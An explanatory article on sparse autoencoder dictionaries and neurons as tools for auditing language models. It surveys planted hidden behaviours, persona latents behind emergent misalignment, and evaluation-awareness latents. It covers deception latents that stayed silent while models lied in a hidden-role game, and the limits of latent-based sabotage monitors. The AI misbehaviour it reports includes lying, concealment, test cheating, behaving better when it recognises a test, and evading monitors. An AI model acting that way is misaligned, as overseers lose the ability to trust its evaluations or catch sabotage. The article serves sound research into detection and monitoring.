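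Even if a model has a fixed set of concepts, each type of dictionary may be able to find only some of them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), summarised in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), that ReLU and JumpReLU latents can pick out only concepts that a flat boundary separates from all the others. They add that TopK latents compete, and that each effectively responds to a wedge of directions.

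Suppose a model represents one concept with strengths from 1 to 2 along some direction, and a different concept with strengths from 3 to 4 along the same direction. A ReLU latent that fires on the weaker concept will also fire on the stronger one. TopK doesn't separate them either, because both concepts point the same way. Researchers have found something like this in small artificial networks, and call these onion features because the concepts sit in layers at different distances from the centre.

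Concepts can also differ in how many dimensions they need. One number may be enough to represent whether a statement is true, while a role-playing story might take many. In synthetic tests by Hindupur and colleagues, TopK poorly reconstructed concepts that needed more dimensions than its fixed number of active latents allowed. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better, but had low F1 scores on concepts that no flat boundary could separate.

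The researchers designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from a learned point. It did well on both kinds of concept in the synthetic tests, and separated concepts better in an image model and in a small language model trained on artificial languages. They don't claim that SpaDE suits every setting, and suggest that perhaps no single design does.

Comparing random seeds can't expose this kind of gap. If a design can't represent some concept, every run will miss it, and perfect agreement between runs would only make the dictionary look more complete than it is. Comparing different designs would be a better test, though it would catch only the gaps they don't share.

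For some concepts, the number of units is also a matter of choice. A model might represent the time of year as a circle, with January next to December. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to capture a shape like this. The dictionary can learn a few directions whose combinations include the whole circle, or it can learn landmarks spaced around the circle. The same circle might take four latents, 12, or 365, and no single number would be correct.

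### The case for stable features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) defends the idea of a fixed set of features. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features out of a total of M, that the features' directions are distinct enough for a reader to recover their strengths, and that the features occur in a rich variety of combinations.

They prove that the M features are then the only efficient way to describe the activations, which is why they call the features atomic. Any dictionary with fewer than M entries that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K entries at once.

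They illustrate the idea with someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a pavement. A single word for "pavement-with-tree" would save effort at first. But to describe a tree in a field, the person would need a second word that cancels the pavement. Once trees and pavements appear separately often enough, having a word for each is more efficient.

A further theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold everything. If such a dictionary is trained well and uses a suitable number of latents per input, it should learn the most common atomic features first, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

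- About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. A standard statistical method for finding directions, principal component analysis, mostly shared none and at best 15%.
- Some general features disappeared as dictionaries grew and more specific ones took over, but came back in the largest dictionaries.

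These results are hard to reconcile with the view that dictionaries divide up the activation space arbitrarily, and they suggest that the splitting seen by other researchers may sometimes be a stage that larger dictionaries pass through. But the theorems assume that atomic features exist, and the tests did not include the internal layers of a model that writes text. If the theory holds for those layers too, two well-trained runs should find the same common features, and the disagreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments would have to come from imperfect training or an unsuitable number of active latents. Their finding that longer training increases agreement fits this explanation.

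Nelson and colleagues also treat much of the instability as reducible through better design. Their modified TopK dictionaries rebuilt activations more accurately and agreed more between runs. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can use identical directions and rebuild the activations equally well, yet activate different latents on the same input. An auditor who draws conclusions from a latent not firing therefore needs both the directions and the firings to be stable.

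Even the atomic theory doesn't provide a coverage figure. It would make coverage meaningful, because there would be a true total number of features, M, to divide by, but Peng and colleagues describe M as unknown and probably very large. Their theory also predicts that a dictionary smaller than M leaves out the rarest features, which fits the frequency rule found by Templeton and colleagues. This would make rare dangers harder to find.

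### Listing neurons instead

Examining neurons avoids the problem of an unknown total, because a model's design fixes their number. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. An auditor could examine every one, and a second auditor would have the same list. Until recently such an audit seemed pointless, because most neurons appeared to mix unrelated concepts.

Several groups challenged that view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as dictionary latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In a task that required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

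The best-known example of a neuron that seemed to mix concepts was in an early image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reinterpreted it in an October essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Cammarata attributes many other apparent mixtures to neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller versions of the image model covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those in larger versions covered particular kinds of car. On this view too, the number of concepts depends on the size of the network.

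*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Some quantitative evidence does support the essay. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 7.8% of neurons that fired most strongly on each token in one Qwen model, and the model's average prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

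inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed per token was about 20 times as high. The explanation of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to read. The test also has the same weakness as explained variance, since a small average loss can hide a large effect on a few rare tokens.

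A complete list of neurons still doesn't cover every concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model produce the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers when it activates and doesn't mention "John", so an auditor searching the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron even though it is listed.

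Other concepts have no neuron of their own. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, although Shone and Dunlap found that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. An auditor who knew which neurons to combine could read such a fact, but would not find it by going through the list one neuron at a time. Tacit knowledge, if models have it, would be even harder to find this way.

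Neurons also make imperfect detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. This resembles the gap between latents and probes, so an inactive neuron is no more reliable than an inactive latent as evidence that a concept is absent.

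Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. The 2–4% that Cammarata counts as not yet understood would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. An auditor who checked every pole on the list would know which ones these were and could record when they fire, which nobody can do for a concept that a dictionary left out.

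## Dictionaries in audits of language models

An auditor can use an incomplete dictionary to find a problem in a model, because a single latent can suggest what to look for. The auditor can then check for it by other means. Researchers have tried this on models with known, planted flaws and on models that companies were about to release, where any flaws were unknown.

### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

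In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of the model with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). The model exploits systematic errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and conceals that it does so.

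That score doesn't measure how much a dictionary or any other tool contributed, because a skilled team might have succeeded without it. Measuring a tool's contribution requires the same auditor to investigate the same models with and without it, which people can't do once they have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor for AuditBench.

One study used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. The agent could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

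The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had another AI model write varied texts for the target to continue. The dictionary gave little benefit overall, regardless of how the researchers had trained the models.

In one case the dictionary helped a lot. The model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user asked about specific legislation, and the agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and eight of 16 with the dictionary. The dictionary had shown latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. A gap this large in the dictionary's favour would arise by chance in just under 1% of comparisons. The researchers picked this example from 56 models, so chance could have produced one such gap, but luck is less likely because the agent used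 the latents to find the right questions. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

Here the dictionary supplied an existence claim, and the model's own answers confirmed the bias. But a relevant latent was not always enough to find the behaviour. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The dictionary showed the agent a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating.

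The agent could infer very little from a latent's absence in the tool's output. The tool recorded activations on 50 generic prompts, kept the 50 strongest latents at each token, and discarded tokens where those latents had no common theme. One of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A latent connected with this behaviour would be unlikely to fire on a generic prompt, and none of the tools that used the model's activations helped the agent find the behaviour.

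The benefit of a dictionary also varied in *How to train your model organism* (2026), which describes audits of models with planted biases about patients. The auditor could use two turns of the conversation to see the strongest latents, with labels that the researchers had rewritten using hospital records. This helped uncover racial biases, as did the other two tools that used the model's internals. Steering, one of those two tools, lowered the auditor's recovery score by 0.21 for biases about age.

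### The persona latents

The dictionary tools in these comparisons showed the latents that fired most strongly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked instead for latents that training had changed. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

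The search had four steps:

1. They ran a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the model before and after the bad training, using 44 test prompts, and measured how much each latent's average activation changed.
2. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original model with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of its responses coherent.
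4. They read the texts on which those ten fired most strongly.

The most powerful latent, called the "toxic persona" latent, fires on speech by morally questionable characters. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm. An auditor who had searched the labels for "insecure code" or "bad advice about cars" would probably have missed most of the ten.

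The size of a latent's increase was a poor guide to how much it affected the behaviour. Of the ten latents that affected the behaviour most, only the toxic persona latent was among the ten with the largest increases. It ranked tenth, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

Wang and colleagues also tested the toxic persona latent as a detector. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but this was partly a result of their method, because they had ranked the latents by their increase in nine of the misaligned models. Training sets that mixed good and bad examples gave better evidence. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the latent's activation rose substantially while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment became visible only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a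 model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

These results support a strong existence claim, and an increase in the toxic persona latent is a useful warning. If the latent stays flat, that is weaker evidence of safety, because different kinds of bad training raised different latents. Training on subtly wrong advice, for instance, tended to raise a latent for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so this latent might not rise much in a model that had only become less truthful.

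The researchers also knew in advance what the misbehaviour was, which most auditors do not. When they ranked latents using only the training examples, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor who did not know what was wrong could have read those 100 descriptions. But the steering step required a way to recognise the misbehaviour, and Wang and colleagues did not know how well the method would work without one.

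The finding extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after similar training and found that latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active. Steering a single latent could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of responses, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

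### Latents for recognising a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using the same before-and-after method in what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Researchers trained a dictionary on the middle layer of one version of the model, then used it to compare the final version with an early one from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The dictionary's reconstruction error stayed stable between versions, which shows that it still worked on the final model but not how good its coverage was.

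The comparison used scenarios designed to tempt the model into harmful actions, such as blackmail or deleting evidence. Latents for "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and discussions of AI safety were among those that rose most. Anthropic interpreted this as growing evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly recognised the scenarios as artificial. The tests could be misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises them as tests.

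To find out, the researchers suppressed ten latents, one at a time, in 100 of these scenarios. They did the same with four directions made without the dictionary. Each was the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario".

| Model and condition | Scenarios with a harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0 of 100 |
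| Claude Sonnet 4.5, random latents suppressed | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluation-awareness directions suppressed | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| The older Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | About 11% |

Every direction in the experiment also reduced how often the model mentioned that it was being tested, though random latents had a smaller effect. The random latents are an important control, because a strong enough push in any direction might have damaged the model's judgement. The result supports the claim that some of the dictionary's latents influenced both the model's recognition of tests and its behaviour in them.

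The latents were much worse as detectors. Anthropic tested whether the four latents' activations predicted which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model would be harmful. Among responses that did not mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak. A low reading on these latents is therefore weak evidence that the model will behave well in a particular scenario.

The steering did not require the dictionary either, since some of the directions made from contrasting prompts also increased harmful behaviour. The dictionary did help the researchers notice the problem, but they also had a clue that did not depend on it, because the model's output had begun to include more statements that it was being tested.

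### Quiet latents as reassurance

In the same system card, Anthropic made two claims that relied on latents being inactive. One was an absence claim about deception. The researchers found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, and cited this to support their view that the model was not trying to fool its evaluators. They added that the experiments were "far from airtight" and could not rule out deception.

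The hedge is necessary, and a better dictionary alone would not change that. A list of changes would omit a deception latent that was equally active in the early and final versions, and a latent that had changed could be far down the list. Anthropic printed the ten largest increases for each set of scenarios, and in GPT-4o nine of the ten most important persona latents ranked below tenth.

Another problem is that Anthropic averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, which can hide a latent that fires strongly on only a few. Suppose a deception latent never fired before training but now fires at strength 10 on five tokens of a 10,000-token transcript. Its average rises by only 0.005. A latent for fictional content that rises by 0.1 on every token would have an average increase 20 times as large, even if the computation at those five tokens caused the model to lie.

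Anthropic also reported that two latents had become less active. One had fired on mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas, and the other on jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic called the decrease suggestive of a genuine improvement in alignment. This is better evidence than the lack of deception latents, because the researchers knew that these latents could fire on the relevant scenarios. It is still not conclusive, because training might have changed how the model represents such personas, so that the old latents no longer fire on them.

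Anthropic has continued to use latents in its audits. In a later system card, it describes monitoring them to follow up isolated cases of a model deceiving by omission. It also lists them among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic monitored transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (2026). According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that card, an automated system found latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts to check.

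Checking many transcripts can make up for a latent's low sensitivity, but not if absorption makes the latent consistently fail to activate on the same kind of deception.

### Lies that the deception latents missed

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception latents on models that were definitely saying something false. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. The model plays the secret leader of one faction, and in the sixth round the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The rules forbid lying, but whoever wins the election can pardon a liar, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

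All 38 models tested lied at least once, but this doesn't establish how often each model lies. The number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model, and one model lied in only two of its ten trials. The prompt also strongly encouraged lying, so the result is weak evidence about what the models would do without that encouragement. The trials do provide clear examples of false statements for testing a dictionary.

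For that test, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a published dictionary for one of Google's Gemma models and searched its automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably during the lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most of the examples, nor did others for falsehoods in politics and the news. The same latents did not fire in selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stockbroker hid insider trading from its managers. The researchers don't report firing rates, so we can't calculate the latents' sensitivity.

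They then tried steering a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, using more than 100 latents that they had picked by hand. Setting latents with deception-related labels to their minimum or maximum did not stop the model from lying about its faction. An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented a lie, but it also made the model's writing much less coherent.
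- Raising a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Raising a latent for people falling for trickery could make the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.

The failed steering is weaker evidence than it seems, because suppressing a latent changes nothing if it is already at zero while the model lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues reported the inactive latents in Gemma and the failed steering in Llama, so we don't know whether this explains the steering result, but we should not treat the two failures as independent.

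### Why the latents might have stayed silent

Several explanations fit these results, and each suggests a different test.

| Explanation | A test that could support it |
|---|---|
| The automatic label is wrong | The latent also fails to fire on ordinary passages about betrayal or manipulation |
| The dictionary has no latent for lying | A probe on the activations separates lies from true statements, but no latent does |
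| The latent represents text about deception, not the act of deceiving | The latent fires on a summary of *Othello* but not when the model lies |
| A more specific latent has absorbed these cases | Another latent, perhaps for games with hidden roles, fires on the lies instead |

One of the researchers' controls shows why the difference between describing deception and deceiving matters. When they suppressed latents for bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas. They took this as a sign that steering worked and that deception was especially difficult to steer. But the equivalent effect of suppressing a latent for deception would be that the model stops mentioning deception. A player who lies by saying "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, so suppressing a correctly labelled latent could have no effect on the lie.

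The secrecy latent suggests another possibility, that the model represents its situation as keeping a secret. If so, an auditor who searched only for "deception" would be using the wrong search term. We would also need to know how often the latent fires when a player keeps a secret without lying.

The game could provide a much sharper test, because the researchers assign each role and therefore know whether a statement is true. They could have the model replay the round in the role of a real Liberal, who would say "I am a Liberal" honestly. A latent that fired on the false statement but not on the true one could not be responding to the words alone. They could also measure the latent's sensitivity by counting how many false statements it missed over many games.

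DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a second experiment, which they present as a success for unlabelled latents. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts meant to elicit insider trading. The overall pattern of latent activity clearly separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But a model can openly make an illegal trade or dishonestly refuse one, so separating trades from refusals doesn't separate lies from truth. The latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", as we would expect if only one group of responses contained trade orders.

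The researchers worked independently with public tools and limited computing power, and they call their findings preliminary. They lost the records of some trials when a hosting service closed. Their results are a good counterexample to the idea that a deception latent must fire whenever a model deceives someone, and a counterexample doesn't need a large sample. But the results are too limited to support the broader claim that dictionaries can't detect lies.

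There is some evidence that starting from labelled responses works better than searching for labelled latents. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post, compares responses in which a deceptive model released by Anthropic concealed or confessed its behaviour. Forty-three latents differed between the two groups after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for each latent stricter in proportion to the number tested. The pattern reappeared in separately released data.

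The difference appeared only in the model's own replies, so averaging over the whole conversation hid it. This is a real example of the averaging problem in the search for changed latents. Some of the 43 latents also reflected writing styles the model had before its deceptive training, so a latent in this group may track the style of a concealing answer rather than the concealment.

### Topic monitoring, where researchers can count misses

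Researchers can measure a detector's sensitivity more easily when they know what every passage is about. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built detectors that label the topic of each token in a response. A company could use them, for example, to stop a billing assistant when it drifts into legal advice. Mallagundla and Patel had an AI model write 10,000 exchanges on seven topics, including law, finance and healthcare, and mark where each topic began and ended. They trained the detectors on latents from two small Gemma 3 models and tested them on 1,500 held-out exchanges.

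The labels on every topic passage made it possible to count both misses and false alarms. The table shows average F1 scores for one type of detector on the larger model. It also shows how much of Gemma's own writing the detector assigned to a topic the user had requested.

| Input to the detector | F1, labelled text | Gemma's own text assigned to a requested topic |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,500 most active latents | 0.874 | 69% |
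| 1,500 latents chosen with topic labels | 0.964 | 95% |
| The original activations, without a dictionary | 0.963 | 95% |

For these seven topics, the latents retained nearly all the information the detector needed. This is close to a coverage claim, but it applies to a group of 1,500 latents, so it doesn't show that any topic has a clean latent of its own. The dictionary allowed a smaller detector, with 2.1 million parameters instead of 20.7 million, but as in the probe comparisons on harmful intent and lies, it was not necessary for accuracy.

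In the first two rows, the most active latents were not the most informative, and choosing latents by topic removed most of the errors. This also matters for audits. Several audit tools select latents by how strongly they fire, because an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has no labels to guide the choice.

Even for ordinary topics, measurement became harder when the model wrote its own text. Mallagundla and Patel had no token labels for Gemma's responses, so they could check only whether the detected topics matched the request. When a requested topic was not detected, either the detector had missed it or Gemma had not written about it. They concluded that in most of these cases Gemma had not written about the topic, partly because the same detectors found nearly every topic in the labelled responses.

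The detectors also had no category for text outside the seven topics. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, the detectors classified most of it as general news. Some detectors were less confident about the inserted text, which could serve as a warning. But one type was about as confident in its labels for the jokes as for real topics, so its confidence could not be used to identify text outside the seven topics.

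## What a safety argument can rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. For a weak AI model, the argument can be short because the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. A developer who can no longer rule out that capability needs a different argument. In 2024, Roger Grosse sketched three candidates in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. ASL-4 was an AI Safety Level in Anthropic's policy, meant for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own.

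Only one of the three sketches depends on dictionaries. Another uses weaker, trusted models to monitor the stronger one, and the third involves studying whether training rewards deception. None was company policy, and Grosse wrote that none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". The dictionary sketch is still worth examining because it contains an absence claim and gives enough detail to check its premises.

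### The claim that sabotage would trigger an alarm

In the sketch, the developer uses a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to find two kinds of latent, which Grosse calls features. High-concern latents, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never fire in ordinary use. Medium-concern latents, such as one for deception, are a problem only in some contexts. A monitor tracks both kinds in deployment. If the high-concern latents fire more than a few times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

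The central claim, labelled C1.1, is that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight "without triggering our feature-based monitoring" and a detailed analysis of the session. In symbols, this is

sabotage ⇒ alarm

which is logically the same as

no alarm ⇒ no sabotage

So C1.1 is an absence claim that relies on latents not firing. A single act of sabotage without an alarm would make it false, so showing that some latent fires during some acts would not establish it. C1.1 needs at least three premises.

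| Premise | Evidence that could support it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has a latent for whatever the model represents when it commits sabotage | Searches for concepts named in advance, with a count of the failures | The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs |
| The latent fires when the model commits sabotage in deployment | Sensitivity measured on realistic cases, including unfamiliar ones | In one experiment, most deception latents stayed silent while a model lied |
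| The model has no other route to sabotage that leaves the latent inactive | Suppression experiments on many different misaligned models | Different kinds of bad training raised different latents in GPT-4o |

A convincing hand-picked latent is partial evidence for the premise that a latent exists, and no evidence for the other two premises. Random samples of latents and reconstruction scores don't support any of the three. Steering a model into misbehaviour shows that a latent can cause the behaviour, but doesn't rule out other causes.

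One reader of the sketch pointed out that it also depends on developers recognising sabotage when they analyse a flagged session and stopping it before it does any harm. The sketch further assumes that the model can't control its own activations well enough to defeat the monitor. Grosse thought such an ability implausible, but wrote that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption and that it was not yet clear how to do so.

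### Finding latents for acts that ordinary data doesn't contain

Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the high-concern latents. A dictionary generally learns latents only for things that occur in its training data, but high-concern latents are those that almost never fire in normal use. The frequency rule therefore implies that ordinary training is least likely to produce the latents that would suit this monitor best.

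Researchers would therefore have to get the relevant activations in some other way. Goldowsky-Dill considered several:

- train the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training, and hope that the latents still work afterwards;
- record the model's activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write;
- prompt the model to behave badly, or perturb its activations until it does;
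- learn a medium-concern latent in harmless settings, such as a role-play about a crooked car salesman, and hope that it also fires in dangerous ones.

Anthropic's experiment with added text about biological weapons gives some support for using transcripts. But a model reading about someone planting a backdoor may be in quite a different state from one planting it. Prompting is also limited because developers want a model that refuses to take catastrophic actions, and such a model would supply no examples. Learning from harmless settings works only if the latent fires in those settings, and most of the deception latents did not fire in the party game that DeLeeuw and colleagues used.

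All these methods depend on latents transferring to what the model does by itself in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers might gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would find it difficult to become highly confident. One suggestion was to work through specific cases, for example by asking how anyone would learn a latent that fires in deployment only when the model is deliberately inserting a backdoor into the code of the server it runs on.

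Grosse agreed that finding high-concern latents was an open problem and might be impossible. If so, a rule combining several latents might still work. For example, an alarm could go off only when a latent for harmful intent is active and latents that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are inactive. The same argument could use circuits instead of single latents.

A combined rule would prevent some false alarms, such as those raised when a model is writing a thriller. But adding a condition can only remove alarms, and some of those removed may be true. The rule would therefore improve specificity but might reduce sensitivity, which C1.1 depends on.

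### What suppression experiments show

Researchers can test whether sabotage depends on a particular latent by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. If suppressing the latent stops the misbehavior, they conclude that the latent was a cause.

A forum critic accepted this as some evidence about which latents contribute to sabotage, but saw no reason to be nearly certain that sabotage requires them. A different combination of latents might produce the same behaviour, the search might have missed a relevant latent, or the mechanism might not consist of latents. The critic also expected the evidence to weaken as models become more intelligent, because they can presumably cause sabotage in more ways.

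The critic is right about the logic. If suppressing latent A stops a model organism from planting bugs, researchers have learned that this model needed A for these tasks, provided that the suppression did not simply damage the model. But C1.1 concerns a different model, and nobody designed its misbehaviour or chose its tasks.

The sketch also includes a broader test, in which a red team trains a model to misbehave in a specific context and the developer checks whether the monitoring catches it. This test requires no assumption about mechanism, but its strength depends on how many models the developer tries and how varied they are. The sketch uses only three such models. One commenter guessed that even if the monitoring worked on all three, it would have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely in deployment.

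Laplace's rule of succession gives a somewhat lower figure. If we start with no idea of the failure rate and then see *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the next case is a failure is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

With three successes, the chance of failure under this rule is 20%, and it would take 98 successes to bring it down to 1%. The rule also assumes that the deployed model resembles the test models as closely as they resemble each other. That assumption is in dispute, so the commenter's more pessimistic guess may be fairer.

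Another commenter said it would be persuasive if researchers found a latent that was necessary for misbehaviour in every case, across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms. They would need to find it with very little tuning on those cases, which makes a lucky match less likely.

The commenter would be more than about 80% confident that such a latent would catch any particular attempt in deployment. If each catch also produced compelling proof and led to a shutdown, the risk from the deployment would fall by a factor of more than five. The commenter thought it unlikely that anyone would find a latent this good, and worried that it might raise too many false alarms.

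### How much silence lowers the probability

A monitor that catches 80% of attempts would prevent a lot of harm, but its silence would still leave considerable doubt. To see how much, let *p* be the probability of sabotage before anyone checks the monitor, *e* the probability that the dictionary has a suitable latent, and *s* the probability that such a latent fires during an attempt. The monitor detects an attempt with probability *d* = *e* × *s*. If it never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

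P(sabotage, given no alarm) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 10%, *e* is 60% and *s* is 70%. The 60% matches the London boroughs result, but here it is only an illustration, since nobody knows the figure for sabotage. Then *d* is 42%, and the probability of sabotage after silence is

(0.1 × 0.58) ÷ (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) = 0.058 ÷ 0.958 ≈ 6%

When the monitor finds nothing, the probability falls only from 10% to 6%. With 80% detection it would fall to about 2%, and with 99% detection to about 0.1%. But 99% detection requires both *e* and *s* to be at least 99%.

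Requiring that no other route exists lowers the chance of detection further. If each of the three premises had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of detection would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If nothing were detected, the probability that the problem is present would then be 2.9%.

Watching for longer does not solve the problem. Suppose a saboteur would make an attempt in every session, and the latent, if it exists, misses each attempt independently 30% of the time. The probability of sabotage is 4.3% after five silent sessions and still 4.3% after a thousand, because the monitor will always be silent if the dictionary has no suitable latent.

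A second monitor can help if it misses different cases. Two independent monitors with 42% detection would both miss an attempt 34% of the time, so if neither flagged anything, the probability would fall from 10% to 3.6%. Two latents from one dictionary are unlikely to be independent, since they share training data and gaps. A trusted model that reads the output might be a better second monitor.

### What an alarm is worth

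False alarms matter much more when the monitor does fire. If *f* is the probability of an alarm when there is no sabotage, then

P(sabotage, given an alarm) = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table again starts from a probability of 10%.

| Detection, *d* | False-alarm rate, *f* | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 10% | 32% | 6.7% |
| 42% | 1% | 82% | 6.1% |
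| 42% | 0.1% | 98% | 6.1% |
| 99% | 10% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 92% | 0.1% |

Reducing a monitor's false alarm rate from 10% to 0.1% makes an alarm much stronger evidence of a problem, but it hardly changes what the absence of an alarm tells us. The probability that there is a problem after an alarm depends heavily on the monitor's specificity, the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alarm.

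How often an alarm is correct also depends on how common sabotage is. If sabotage occurs in one session in 10,000, a monitor that flags 42% of sabotaged sessions and 1% of the others will be right about once in 240 alarms. Reading 240 flagged sessions to find one case of sabotage could be well worth the effort.

The rule for high-concern latents leaves much less room for error, because a handful of alarms leads to the model's withdrawal. If "a handful" means five and the model handles 100 million sessions, the developer would need a false-alarm rate below about one in 20 million sessions to avoid withdrawing a harmless model. Checking a rate this low would take a huge amount of ordinary traffic, but a widely used model produces plenty.

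Existence evidence can justify installing a monitor. A latent that fires on 42% of sabotage attempts gives the developer a chance to stop those attempts, even if the developer doesn't know the figure in advance. The monitor is useful as long as it raises some true alarms and the false ones don't take too much work to investigate.

Reassurance requires more, because the developer has to show that the detection rate is high. Unjustified reassurance can be worse than having no monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 58% of sabotage attempts, and the developer responds to its silence by giving the model twice as many opportunities for sabotage. The expected number of undetected attempts would then be 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times what it would be without the monitor.

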